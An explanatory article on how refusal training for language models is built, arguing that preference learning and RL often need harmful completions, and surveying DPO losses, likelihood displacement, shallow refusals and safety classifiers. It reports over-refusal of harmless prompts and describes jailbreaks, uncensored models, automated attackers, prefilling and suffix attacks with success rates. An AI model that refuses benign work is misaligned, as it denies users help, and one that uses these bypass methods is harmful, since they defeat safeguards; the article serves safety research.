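# Why refusal training needs harmful completions, and where they come from

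## What refusal training is and where harmful text enters it

Refusal training teaches a language model to decline some requests, such as those for help with a burglary or a poison. Each developer has a policy on what its model should not do. A harmful prompt is a request that the policy rules out, and a harmful completion is a response that fulfils such a request. In this context, researchers use "aligned model" to mean only a model that has had refusal training, though the phrase can mean far more elsewhere.

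Much refusal training uses harmful completions, which are examples of the text the model must not write. Developers collect these examples and train the model to prefer other responses. Aligned models usually refuse to write such text, so developers often get it from models that do not refuse. Whether they need to depends largely on the stage of training.

### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

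Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), an unusually detailed account of how an open model was built, reports pretraining on 25 trillion tokens. The result is a base model, which continues the text it is given. Given a question, it may answer, or it may produce more questions, because questions on web pages often come in lists.

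Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a pretrained model to behave like an assistant. Developers collect prompts paired with good responses, and the model learns to imitate the responses. NVIDIA used over 18 million samples, covering tasks ranging from competition mathematics to working in a computer terminal.

Imitation gives the model only good responses, while preference learning also gives it worse ones for comparison. Each preference pair consists of one prompt and two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected. *RISA* (2026), a paper on calibrating refusals, describes two ways of using human preferences. OpenAI used the first to train InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. After SFT, it used ranked responses to train a reward model, a second model that scores responses, and then used reinforcement learning to push the main model towards high scores. Direct preference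 optimization (DPO) came later and trains the main model directly on the pairs, without a reward model.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses to a prompt, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scorer may be a reward model, a classifier, or a program that checks whether the answer to a sum is correct.

Real pipelines vary in which of these parts they use and in what order. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open model family, describes SFT, then preference tuning, then RL. NVIDIA ran RL with checkable rewards both before and after RL from human feedback, and its released model was trained without DPO. Neither pipeline has a separate stage for refusals. The safety examples are mixed in with the general training data and can be a small part of it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses the Olmo 3 recipe, reports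 2.1 million SFT examples and 150,000 preference pairs. About 11,000 of the examples and 2,200 of the pairs come from CoCoNot, a safety dataset.

### Four kinds of safety data

People speak of "safety data" or "harmful data" as if it were one substance. A safety dataset can hold four different things, and many datasets hold only some of them:

- harmful prompts, meaning the bare requests
- refusals
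- harmful completions
- labels or scores, such as a verdict that a response is unsafe, a category of harm, or a mark for which of two responses someone preferred

Two well-known public datasets differ in their labels. According to *Refusing Intent, Not Form* (2026), BeaverTails attaches safety annotations and preferences to questions and their responses, while PKU-SafeRLHF adds harm categories, severity levels and separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness.

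A person can easily write a harmful prompt, and any aligned model will supply as many refusals as needed. Labels can be harder to get because some of them require a harmful completion. For example, an unsafe response has to exist before it can be graded for severity. So a dataset with no harmful completions in it may still depend on some that a person or a model wrote earlier for another purpose.

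### One request, stage by stage

In a mild example, a user asks how to get into a neighbour's locked house while the neighbour is away, and the developer's policy is to decline. The placeholder [harmful answer] stands for the response that the policy forbids.

During pretraining, nobody makes requests of the model. The training text probably includes crime novels, locksmiths' forums and police advice on burglary, and nobody has marked any of it as forbidden, so the resulting base model is unlikely to refuse. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) tested several model families at successive stages and describe the base models as permissive, with near-zero refusal. But on a benchmark that uses harmless requests to measure needless refusals, the base version of Qwen3.5 refused 27.9%, while their other four base models refused between 2% and 4%. One possible reason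 is that pretraining data now includes assistant-style text. A base model that doesn't refuse may also fail to give a usable answer. On some tests, fewer than half of a base model's replies were fit to score.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate a refusal paired with each harmful request. If the request is for help entering someone else's home, the target response declines and might suggest phoning the neighbour. NVIDIA produced its refusals by wrapping harmful prompts in instructions that elicit a safe reply, then filtering the results with a classifier. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes the usual training data as a weighted mixture of refusals to harmful prompts and ordinary helpful answers; more weight on the refusals makes the model safer but may make it less useful. The training examples themselves contain no harmful answers. Harmful answers may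 still be involved indirectly, because a classifier that recognises unsafe responses has usually learned from labelled examples of them.

Preference learning is where the bad answer comes in. The request now has two responses, with the refusal as chosen and [harmful answer] as rejected, which is how *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) sets out a safety pair for DPO. The developer must have the bad answer in hand before training starts, and developers get it in different ways:

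- NVIDIA, building pairs for its reward model, used jailbreaks, meaning inputs or interventions that make an aligned model comply. It also simply asked, and kept whatever a moderation classifier flagged as harmful. Five open models supplied the candidates.
- The team behind *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compared two sources of refusals, human-written ones and ones that its own SFT model produced under instruction, and chose the model's. The rejected side was what the same SFT model had answered unprompted by any such instruction.
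- For *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a project on Portuguese-language models, an edited copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with its refusals suppressed wrote the rejected answers. The unedited model wrote the refusals.

Many safety pairs contain no harmful text. If a user is locked out of their own house and asks how to get in, the chosen response is a helpful answer and the rejected response is a needless refusal. Developers include such pairs so that the model does not learn to refuse every question about locks. The DPO data that Neuwinger and colleagues built contains 53,184 pairs on benign prompts and 5,088 on harmful prompts.

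In RL, nobody needs to write a harmful answer beforehand. The model produces several responses to each request, and the scorer rewards refusals and penalizes harmful answers, such as a break-in guide. Training can penalize a harmful answer only if the model produces one. In the safety RL described in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), a small Qwen model generated eight responses to each harmful prompt. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), on NVIDIA's next, larger model, describes a more aggressive search. An automated attacker rewrites harmful prompts and tries them on an early version of the model trained only with SFT. The developers use the rewrites that often succeed as prompts in RL, and the harmful completions serve only to show that a prompt works.

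*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports how often the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models gave unsafe answers at different training stages on SORRY-Bench, a test made of requests that a model should refuse. The rate was 39.0% for the base model and 3.0% after SFT for the ordinary assistant version. It rose after DPO and ended at 3.9% after RL. Nearly all of the fall therefore came during SFT, which can run on refusals alone. This does not show that harmful completions are useless in DPO, because the preference data also covered coding, science and much else, and any of it could have moved the rate.

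### Three jobs, and the models that might do them

A developer who doesn't want to write thousands of burglary guides by hand can use models for three tasks. The first is writing harmful prompts, or rewriting them until they get past another model's refusals. A model used for this is called an attacker model. The second task is writing the harmful completions. The third is judging whether a response complied, whether it was unsafe, or which of two responses is better. One model can do more than one of these tasks.

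Refusals can get in the way of all three. Neuwinger and colleagues report that a highly aligned model is likely to refuse even to translate a harmful prompt, so their pipeline takes the dangerous words out before translation and fills the gaps afterwards. Judging can also go wrong, even though the judge only reads. *Building Helpful-Only Large Language Models* (Ko, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a policy counts information about dangerous substances as harmless if it is likely to be available on the web. An aligned model given that policy still marked such a response as harmful, applying the policy from its training instead of the one in the prompt.

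A base model seldom refuses requests because it has had no assistant training, but it also follows instructions badly. A helpful-only model has been trained as an assistant to follow every request, with no training to refuse. Ko and colleagues trace the use of helpful-only models to Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022. In that method, a helpful-only model answered harmful prompts, criticised its answers against a list of principles, and revised them. Companies have mostly not released helpful-only models or their training data.

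An uncensored model is a public model without refusals, either because someone removed them or because nobody trained them in. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts only models whose refusals were deliberately removed, and it found 3,471 original ones on the model-sharing site HuggingFace between January 2024 and March 2026, so models of this kind are in ample supply.

### The argument in four steps

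The case that refusal training depends on models that do not refuse runs like this:

1. Learning to refuse needs a signal that separates refusing from complying.
2. For much of refusal training, that signal requires actual harmful completions.
3. Aligned models rarely write harmful completions when asked.
4. So developers need a source that does not refuse.

Chae, Jin and Kim (2025) make nearly this argument in *From Threat to Tool*. They write that alignment methods based on reinforcement learning still need dispreferred responses as well as preferred ones, and that well-aligned models such as GPT-4 often refuse to generate the dispreferred ones. They call the shortage of such examples a major obstacle.

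Premise 1 is largely uncontroversial. Training a model to be better at mathematics or code does not teach it which requests to refuse. Some Olmo 3 models went straight from the base model into RL on mathematics or on code, and they still gave unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench 35.1% and 25.7% of the time, respectively.

Premise 2, that the signal requires harmful completions, is in dispute. SFT on refusals uses none, and *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), citing earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, reports that making refusals about 5% of the training examples is often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of harmful prompts. Including harmful completions can also fail to produce refusals. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts to train a small Brazilian model with DPO on safety pairs, which include harmful completions. The model kept complying each time, and its developers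 turned to SFT on safety examples. In one attempt, the model learned to rank its training pairs almost perfectly, but its free responses didn't change. The paper attributes the failures to a small dataset and a strong existing habit of compliance, so they may not carry over to larger efforts.

Neuwinger and colleagues got better results with the Swiss model Apertus. It gave unsafe answers to 10.3% of harmful non-English prompts before their training, 3.0% after SFT, and 1.4% after they added DPO. With a Llama model, the same DPO step did not improve results on that test (1.7% before, 2.0% after). A defender of premise 2 can argue from the Apertus result that training on refusals alone leaves some unsafe answers, and that harmful completions are needed to reduce them further.

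Premise 3, that aligned models rarely write harmful text, depends partly on the model. Chae and colleagues gave harmful prompts from four benchmarks, without any attack, to three small models that developers had trained to refuse. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses 2.15% of the time on average, Qwen2.5-7B 4.69%, and Mistral-7B 26.76%.

Whether sampling produces enough harmful completions also depends on how many a developer needs. At Llama's rate, 100,000 requests would still yield about 2,000. Neuwinger and colleagues collected their 5,088 harmful pairs this way, sampling their own fine-tuned model three times per prompt and keeping the harmful completions. Most prompts produced none and therefore gave no pair. The completions collected this way come from the prompts where the model is weakest. Those may be the ones worth training on, or they may leave the gravest topics with no examples.

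The conclusion in step 4 also does not specify what kind of source the harmful text must come from. A helpful-only or uncensored model would work, and so might an aligned model under a jailbreak, an early checkpoint that has not yet learned to refuse, or a human writer.

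## Why preference learning needs a bad answer to compare with

The claim that refusal training requires harmful completions is strongest in preference learning, which works by comparing a preferred response with a rejected one. The formulas require a rejected response, but they don't specify how bad it has to be or whether it matters who wrote it.

### The two losses

Reward models and DPO both rest on the Bradley-Terry model, an old formula for paired comparisons. It assumes that each response has a hidden score, and that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between the scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, start from it:

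$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two responses, $r(x,y)$ is the score of a response, and $y_1 \succ y_2$ means the person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability.

Training a reward model means finding scores that make the recorded preferences likely. The loss to minimise is

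$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $D$ is the set of preference pairs, $y_w$ is the chosen response, $y_l$ is the rejected one, $r_\phi$ is the reward model with adjustable weights $\phi$, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the pairs, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. The loss is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one.

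The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of responses to the same prompt, so adding 100 to all of those scores doesn't change it. A reward model therefore can't learn that refusing is good in itself, only that it is better than something else in the data. If no response in the data complied with a burglary request, the model's score for a burglary guide is a guess.

*Addition by Subtraction*, from November 2026, still lists reinforcement learning from human feedback among the main tools of safety alignment. DPO removes the separate reward model by a piece of algebra. The RL stage looks for a model $\pi$ that earns high rewards without straying far from a reference model $\pi_{ref}$, normally the model as it stood after SFT. A number $\beta$ sets the price of straying. The best solution to this problem has a known form, and solving it for the reward gives

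$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, far too expensive to compute. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one subtracts the scores of two responses to the same prompt. That is why a harmful answer to some other request won't do as the rejected half of a pair. Putting the difference into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

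$$\mathcal{L}_{DPO}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\theta$ its weights. Each logarithm of a ratio measures how far training has moved the probability of one response away from where it began.

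In the example of the request for help getting into a neighbour's house, the refusal is chosen and [harmful answer] is rejected. We use $\beta = 0.1$, the value used for Index. Before the first update the model and its reference are identical, so both log-ratios are 0, $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, and the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$. If training then moves the log-ratio to +2 for the refusal and −8 for the harmful answer, the refusal is about 7 times as likely as before and the harmful answer about 1/3,000 as likely. The term in brackets is now $0.1 \times (2 - (-8)) = 1$, so $\sigma(1) = 0.731$ and the loss is 0.313. Making the harmful answer less likely accounts for 8 of the 10 units of difference between the log-ratios.

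Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The size of the update depends on a weight that reflects how wrongly the model still orders the pair. In the example, this weight is 0.5 at the start and 0.27 at the later point. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing the weight could make the model degenerate. Without the rejected response, training would only raise the refusal's log-probability, which is close to what SFT on refusals already does.

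However, the loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −5 and −15 also differ by 10, so they also give a loss of 0.313, even though the refusal is now about 150 times less likely than when training began. The probability taken from these two responses must go to others, and the formula doesn't control which.

### When both answers are refusals

An aligned model that answers the burglary request twice will probably refuse both times. One refusal might be curt and the other might suggest phoning the neighbour, and a rater might prefer the second. This pair is valid data, but because both responses decline, they differ only in length, warmth and wording, so the model learns only those differences.

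The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. If both responses in a pair are refusals that open with the same words, those words contribute the same amount to both log-ratios in the formula and cancel out of the loss. The pair then gives no training signal for the opening, where the response becomes a refusal.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) found that preference training can make a model refuse less often when most of its training pairs compare one refusal with another. The researchers took two models that already refused most harmful requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and drew two responses from each model to every prompt in their SORRY-Bench training data. A judge model sorted the responses into refusals and non-refusals. The researchers labelled refusals as preferred over non-refusals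 and used a reward model to break ties. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. They then ran DPO to make the models refuse more, but on the training prompts Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusal rates fell similarly on prompts held back from training.

Preference training optimizes only the gap between the two responses, so the gap can widen while both lose probability to other responses. Razin and colleagues call this likelihood displacement and reproduced it with one-word answers. When they trained a small model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and that of "Yes" rose sharply. A language model represents each word as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and the update moves along the difference between the vectors for the two words. "No" and "Never" share most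 of their meaning, so the difference contains little of it, and a word with the opposite meaning, such as "Yes", can lie in that direction.

For whole responses, they measure the similarity of a pair with a score:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2$$

$H^+$ and $H^-$ are the sums of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the chosen and the rejected response. The score's first term is their inner product, which is large when they point the same way, and the second is the squared length of $H^+$. A high score means the two responses are similar. Pairs of two refusals tended to score high, as did pairs of two harmful answers, and training on either kind alone lowered the refusal rate. Training with DPO on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores (adjusted for length) raised refusal rates instead. DPO also worked as intended on a set of human-labeled pairs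 whose responses came from a mixture of base and aligned models.

These models were small and trained only on harmful prompts, and Razin and colleagues do not say that DPO always fails this way. Still, the experiment is a direct test of whether refusals can replace harmful completions as the rejected responses, and it shows that they can't, at least when most pairs in the dataset have a refusal as the rejected response.

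The rejected answer may not need to be a *good* burglary guide. The contrast that matters is between declining and complying, and neither loss measures whether the instructions would work. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes that DPO's results depend mainly on the quality of the chosen responses and comparatively little on the quality of the rejected ones. That finding is about DPO in general, and refusals could be an exception. If it holds for refusals too, a clumsy or inaccurate harmful completion would work nearly as well as an expert one, and a developer could use a much weaker source.

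### How reinforcement learning uses up its bad answers

RL can use the model's own bad answers, but only while the model still produces them. Many current methods sample a group of responses to each prompt, score them, and make each response more or less likely according to how far its score is above or below the group's average. If all the responses refuse and the scorer only checks for refusal, every score equals the average and the prompt provides no training signal.

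Suppose that 2% of a model's responses to harmful prompts are harmful, and that the developer draws eight per prompt, as the Qwen3Guard team did. The chance that all eight are refusals is $0.98^8 \approx 0.85$. About 85% of the prompts then yield no contrast, and the computation spent on them teaches the model nothing about refusing. As the model improves, the waste grows:

| Harmful share of responses | Prompts with no harmful response in 8 draws | Draws needed for an even chance of one |
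|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 7 |
| 2% | 85% | 35 |
| 0.5% | 96% | 139 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 693 |

The calculation assumes that every prompt is equally likely to draw a harmful response, which makes the method look better than it is. If the same 2% came entirely from one prompt in twenty, each with a 40% failure rate, then the other 95% of prompts would produce no harmful response in eight draws. A scorer that grades more finely wouldn't help much, because it would find only differences of style among eight refusals, as in a preference pair made of two refusals.

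A model that refuses a harmful prompt eight times out of eight may still need training, because eight responses are too few to rule out rare failures. A failure rate of 0.1% may be acceptable for a model with few users, but it means a thousand harmful answers in every million harmful requests. People who want those answers will also reword their requests, and eight refusals show only that the model refuses the training prompt as written.

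Fixed preference datasets have the same scarcity when developers sample them from a model that has already learned to refuse. The pairs of two refusals in the experiment by Razin and colleagues are an example. Ko and colleagues also faced this scarcity when they were training a helpful-only model and wanted pairs in which compliance beats refusal. They added more refusals, written by GPT-4o mini, rather than more compliant answers, because most strong models are already aligned and compliant answers to harmful prompts are hard to generate.

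Developers can collect more bad answers by sampling more responses, or by searching for prompts that still elicit bad answers, as NVIDIA's automated attacker does. Otherwise they have to get the bad answers from another source.

### Whose bad answer to use

A response is on-policy if the model in training produced it, and off-policy if it came from anywhere else, such as another model, a person, or an old dataset. Off-policy negatives remain available after the model stops producing its own, so a model that no longer writes burglary guides can still learn from one from another source. However, the two responses in a pair may then differ in more than whether they comply with the request.

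Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, tested how much this matters. They fine-tuned six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on a mixture of general and safety data, then ran DPO on different sets of pairs built from the same 10,000 prompts. In one set, the model wrote several responses and a reward model picked the best and the worst. In two others, the model's own response was the rejected one, and the chosen response came from either GPT-4o or the original dataset. They also tried the dataset's original pairs, and pairs made of the best and worst responses the reward model found in a pool from eleven models. They then gave each trained model 100 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark. The table shows the percentage of responses that a GPT-4o judge gave the worst possible score for harmfulness, so lower is better.

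| Model | GPT-4o chosen, own rejected | Dataset chosen, own rejected | Dataset's original pairs | Pool of 11 models | Own answers on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 53 | 51 | 22 | 25 | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56 | 64 | 27 | 30 | 16 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 30 | 31 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 52 | 56 | 25 | 5 | 3 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 66 | 69 | 35 | 30 | 27 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 66 | 68 | 41 | 39 | 29 |

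Using the model's own answers as both the chosen and the rejected answer gave the safest results for all six models, while taking the chosen answer from a stronger model gave some of the least safe. A second set of harmful prompts produced the same pattern. The source of the answers made almost no difference on general tests of knowledge and reasoning.

Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to surface cues. If GPT-4o wrote every chosen response and a 7-billion-parameter model wrote every rejected one, the model being trained can tell them apart by style without learning to recognize harm. In support of this, the DPO loss dropped to nearly zero within the first few steps when GPT-4o's answers were the chosen ones, far faster than with the model's own answers. A simple linear classifier could also separate GPT-4o's responses from the model's with almost no overlap. Across all the datasets,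 training on pairs that such a classifier could separate moderately well produced the safest models. Results got worse again when the two sides were very hard to tell apart, presumably because they differed too little in safety for the model to learn from.

It is still unclear what the cue is. With pairs that combined the dataset's chosen answers with the model's own rejected ones, 51% of responses got the worst score. The researchers then removed one possible cue at a time from these pairs. The share of responses with the worst score was 49% after they matched the average lengths, 60% after they stripped out stray formatting, and 53% when they kept only pairs whose two answers were equally relevant to the prompt.

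The table's columns also don't correspond neatly to on-policy and off-policy data. Neither answer in the dataset's original pairs came from the model being trained, yet these pairs did far better than those that used the model's own answers as the rejected ones. For Llama-2-7B, replacing the dataset's rejected answers with the model's own raised the harmful share from 22% to 51%. The problem seems to arise when a response's source reveals its label, since off-policy text alone can't explain these results.

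The design doesn't rule out another explanation. The models had been through safety fine-tuning before DPO, and the scheme marked their own answers as rejected without checking that the answers were harmful. Some may have been good refusals, and marking those as rejected would train the model away from its own way of refusing, even without style cues.

Razin and colleagues also sampled both sides of each pair from the model in training, but they saw a collapse where Wang and colleagues had success. This is probably because the models started from different points. Razin and colleagues' models already refused at least three-quarters of the prompts, and with only two draws per prompt, most pairs had no harmful side. Wang and colleagues used models with much lighter training and picked the extremes from several draws. On-policy pairs seem to work better as long as the model still produces both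 harmful and harmless answers. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) reports that the kind of preference data a model benefits from changes over the course of training, which is consistent with this, although the paper is about alignment in general.

One compromise is to take the rejected answers from a close relative of the model. For its DPO baseline, *QA-LIGN* (2025) paired chosen answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with rejected answers from an uncensored variant of the same model, using 1,600 harmful prompts. The Tucano project did something similar with an edited copy of Qwen. The two answers in such a pair should share vocabulary, formatting and phrasing, and differ mainly in whether they comply. This is inferred from the models' shared origin, and it would be worth testing against pairs whose rejected answers come from an unrelated uncensored model.

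The style of the chosen answers can also affect what the model learns. *Index SLM Technical Report* stopped using human-written refusals because its model assigned them low probability. Training the model towards them made it refuse too much and lose other abilities, while refusals in its own words had neither effect.

### Refusals that are only a few tokens deep

In a preference pair, training pushes the model away from the harmful text. Harmful text can also serve as context, as the beginning of an answer from which the model has to recover. This use goes back to Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), who argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that refusals at the time depended almost entirely on the first few tokens of the response.

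The evidence came from Llama-2 and Gemma, both now old. On HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, the chat version of Llama-2-7B began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which had no refusal training, gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time. Starting its responses with a few words of refusal cut that rate to as low as 2.1%, so a model can look safe after learning only how to begin a refusal. When given the first several tokens of a harmful answer, the chat models went on to produce harmful content more than half the time, compared with almost never without those tokens.

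A little arithmetic shows how this can happen. Write a harmful answer $h$ to prompt $x$ as a first token $h_1$ followed by the rest, $h_{>1}$. Its probability is

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x) \times \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Training can push the probability of the full answer toward zero by lowering the probability of its first token, while the probability of the rest given that token stays close to 1. The model will then still complete the answer for anyone who gets past the first token.

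Ordinary training data does little to correct this, because the shortage of negatives also exists within single responses. People who write SFT examples don't write responses that start a burglary guide and then switch to a refusal. And in RL, as Qi and colleagues point out, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely samples a harmful opening, so it is rarely penalised for continuing one.

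To fix this, the researchers built the missing examples, only 256 of them, each with a harmful prompt, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the model was trained to refuse straight after the prompt. The other half, it first saw between 1 and 100 tokens of the harmful answer and had to break off and refuse. Llama-2-7B-Chat itself generated the refusals, and a copy that the researchers had jailbroken by fine-tuning generated the harmful answers. To preserve the model's general usefulness, they mixed in harmless instructions, four for every safety example, with the original model's answers as targets.

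The table gives the share of harmful responses under attack, before and after this training.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Machine-optimised text added to the prompt (HEx-PHI) | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| The same attack on AdvBench prompts | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Worst of many samples at varied settings (HEx-PHI) | 54.9% | 11.3% |
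| The same attack on MaliciousInstruct prompts | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The model became slightly less useful. Its win rate against a fixed reference model on ordinary instructions fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. Someone with access to the weights could still undo the refusals by fine-tuning on harmful data, though in several cases less thoroughly than before.

The training objective here is plain imitation, so this example is an exception to the simple rule that SFT needs only refusals while preference learning needs harmful text. It also shows that a small amount of harmful text can be enough. The model saw at most the first 100 tokens of each harmful answer, and at most 25,600 tokens of harmful text in total. But because the comparison is with the original model, it doesn't separate the effect of the harmful openings from that of the extra plain refusals. The plain refusals can hardly explain the first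 two rows, since the original model already refused nearly everything when nobody tampered with the start of its response. It's less clear how much they contributed to the results for the other attacks.

Chae and colleagues cite the finding about shallow refusals as an inspiration for their method of getting harmful completions from aligned models.

### Classifiers that read answers and classifiers that read prompts

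Developers also train separate models to safeguard the main one. An input classifier checks the prompt before the main model answers, and an output classifier checks the response and blocks it if it is harmful. The two classifiers need different training data because each, like the preference losses, depends on contrasting examples.

An output classifier has to distinguish between two responses to the same prompt, because the burglary request may lead to a refusal or to [harmful answer]. If its training data paired harmful prompts only with refusals, it would have no example of what to block. It might learn to flag anything that follows a dangerous question, including refusals. It would also be unprepared for a harmful answer to an innocent-looking question, where reading the output is most valuable. A developer can avoid collecting completions by giving a general-purpose model a written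 policy and asking it to judge, but that model also had to learn somewhere what a harmful answer looks like.

An input classifier's harmful training examples are requests. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on an open input classifier from the company Astroware AI, shows how well such a classifier can perform when trained on requests alone. The training corpus has 1,259,451 prompts, including small parts held back for testing. Of these, 440,545 (35.0%) are harmful, 47.9% are harmless but similar to a harmful prompt, and 17.2% are everyday requests. The developers generated the prompts using a written set of rules with 2,940 subcategories, a method they took from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Across seven public benchmarks, the smaller of the two models, with 0.8 billion parameters, missed 9.5% of harmful prompts on average and wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. The release doesn't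 judge responses, but the developers plan to add that later.

The corpus also relies on contrast, but between prompts. For each harmful subcategory, the developers wrote a harmless counterpart with the same topic and much of the same vocabulary, so that only the intent differs. In an early version, they had translated only the harmful prompts into other languages, and the classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near-total confidence. Translating both sides of each pair removed the shortcut. Wang and colleagues suspect the same kind of mistake in their preference data, although here the cue is easy to identify.

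The project used no harmful completions, but it still had to deal with refusals, because some of the large general-purpose models it used to translate the prompts declined to do so. A filter that searched for English phrases missed a refusal in Swahili, which entered the data as a harmless prompt. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes the replacement filter, which compares the meaning of each translation with 16 standard refusals in several languages and discards anything too similar.

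## Training that does without written harmful answers

HaloGuard takes only requests as input, so it can be trained on requests alone. A language model also has to write an answer, but perhaps it can similarly learn to refuse from harmful prompts paired with good responses. If so, nobody has to write harmful answers, such as a burglary guide, and premise 2 is false for much of refusal training.

Since 2023, developers have tried several ways to train refusal without written harmful answers. Some use only prompts. Others still involve harmful completions, but in less obvious places than preference pairs, such as the data used to fit a scorer or the model's own responses during RL.

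### Imitating refusals

The simplest method is SFT on refusals. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) measured how many examples it takes, using LLaMA and Falcon base models. After ordinary instruction tuning with no safety examples, LLaMA-7B gave unsafe responses to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions they checked by hand.

Their safety data began as 2,000 questions from a dataset that Anthropic built by hiring people to provoke harmful responses from a model. Bianchi and colleagues left out the recorded responses because many came from models with no safety training, and they point out that Anthropic itself advises against training assistants on its data. They had GPT-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, write safe responses instead, most of them refusals. GPT-3.5-turbo also turned each question into an instruction, so a question about how to break into a house became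 a request for a written guide.

They mixed between 100 and 2,000 of the new examples into 20,000 general ones. Harmfulness began to fall with the first 100, and 500 to 1,000 were enough to reduce it substantially. Scores on general benchmarks hardly changed. The form of the prompts also mattered. Models trained on the original questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on the reworded versions, although the topics were the same.

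The training also caused over-refusal. Bianchi and colleagues tried 50 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing weeds, and the model with 2,000 safety examples responded to more than half of them with exaggerated caution. They suspect that the training data had too few harmless prompts of this kind. If they are right, the model lacked contrasting prompts, as HaloGuard did when it flagged Chinese small talk. Adding more of these harmless prompts with helpful answers should fix the problem, and harmful completions would not help.

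The evaluation still relied on harmful text. To score the models' responses, the researchers trained a small classifier on Anthropic's recorded conversations, which the hired workers had rated from 0 to 4 for harmfulness. The classifier's training data therefore included the responses that the researchers had kept out of the models' training set. Because that data contained only provocations, the classifier also gave high harm scores to ordinary helpful answers. The researchers checked their results with a second version that was also trained on 2,000 harmless examples.

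GPT-3.5-turbo could supply refusals because OpenAI had already trained it to refuse, using data that OpenAI has not released. Strictly, then, the experiment shows that one model can learn to refuse from another model's refusals. But using a model's refusals seems more convenient than necessary, since a few people could write 1,000 by hand in a few weeks.

The more serious limit is that the tests used plain requests. Bianchi and colleagues expected skilled attackers to get past their models. The later finding that refusal training of that period mainly affected the first few tokens of a response also suggests that such attacks would work.

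### Scoring answers against written rules

The scorer in RL has to distinguish refusals from harmful answers, which a reward model trained only on helpfulness can't do. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) plotted such a model's scores for perfect refusals, clumsy refusals and answers with forbidden content, and found no separation between the three groups.

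Their solution, developed at OpenAI, was to break the safety policy into simple statements about a response, for example that it contains a short apology, that it judges the user, or that it complies. A grader model estimates the probability that each statement is true. The total reward is

$$R_{tot}(p,c) = R_{rm}(p,c) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

where $p$ is the prompt, $c$ the response, $R_{rm}$ the ordinary helpfulness score, $\phi_i$ the grader's estimates (and some combinations of them), and $w_i$ the weight of each. For prompts that call for a flat refusal, $N$ is 20.

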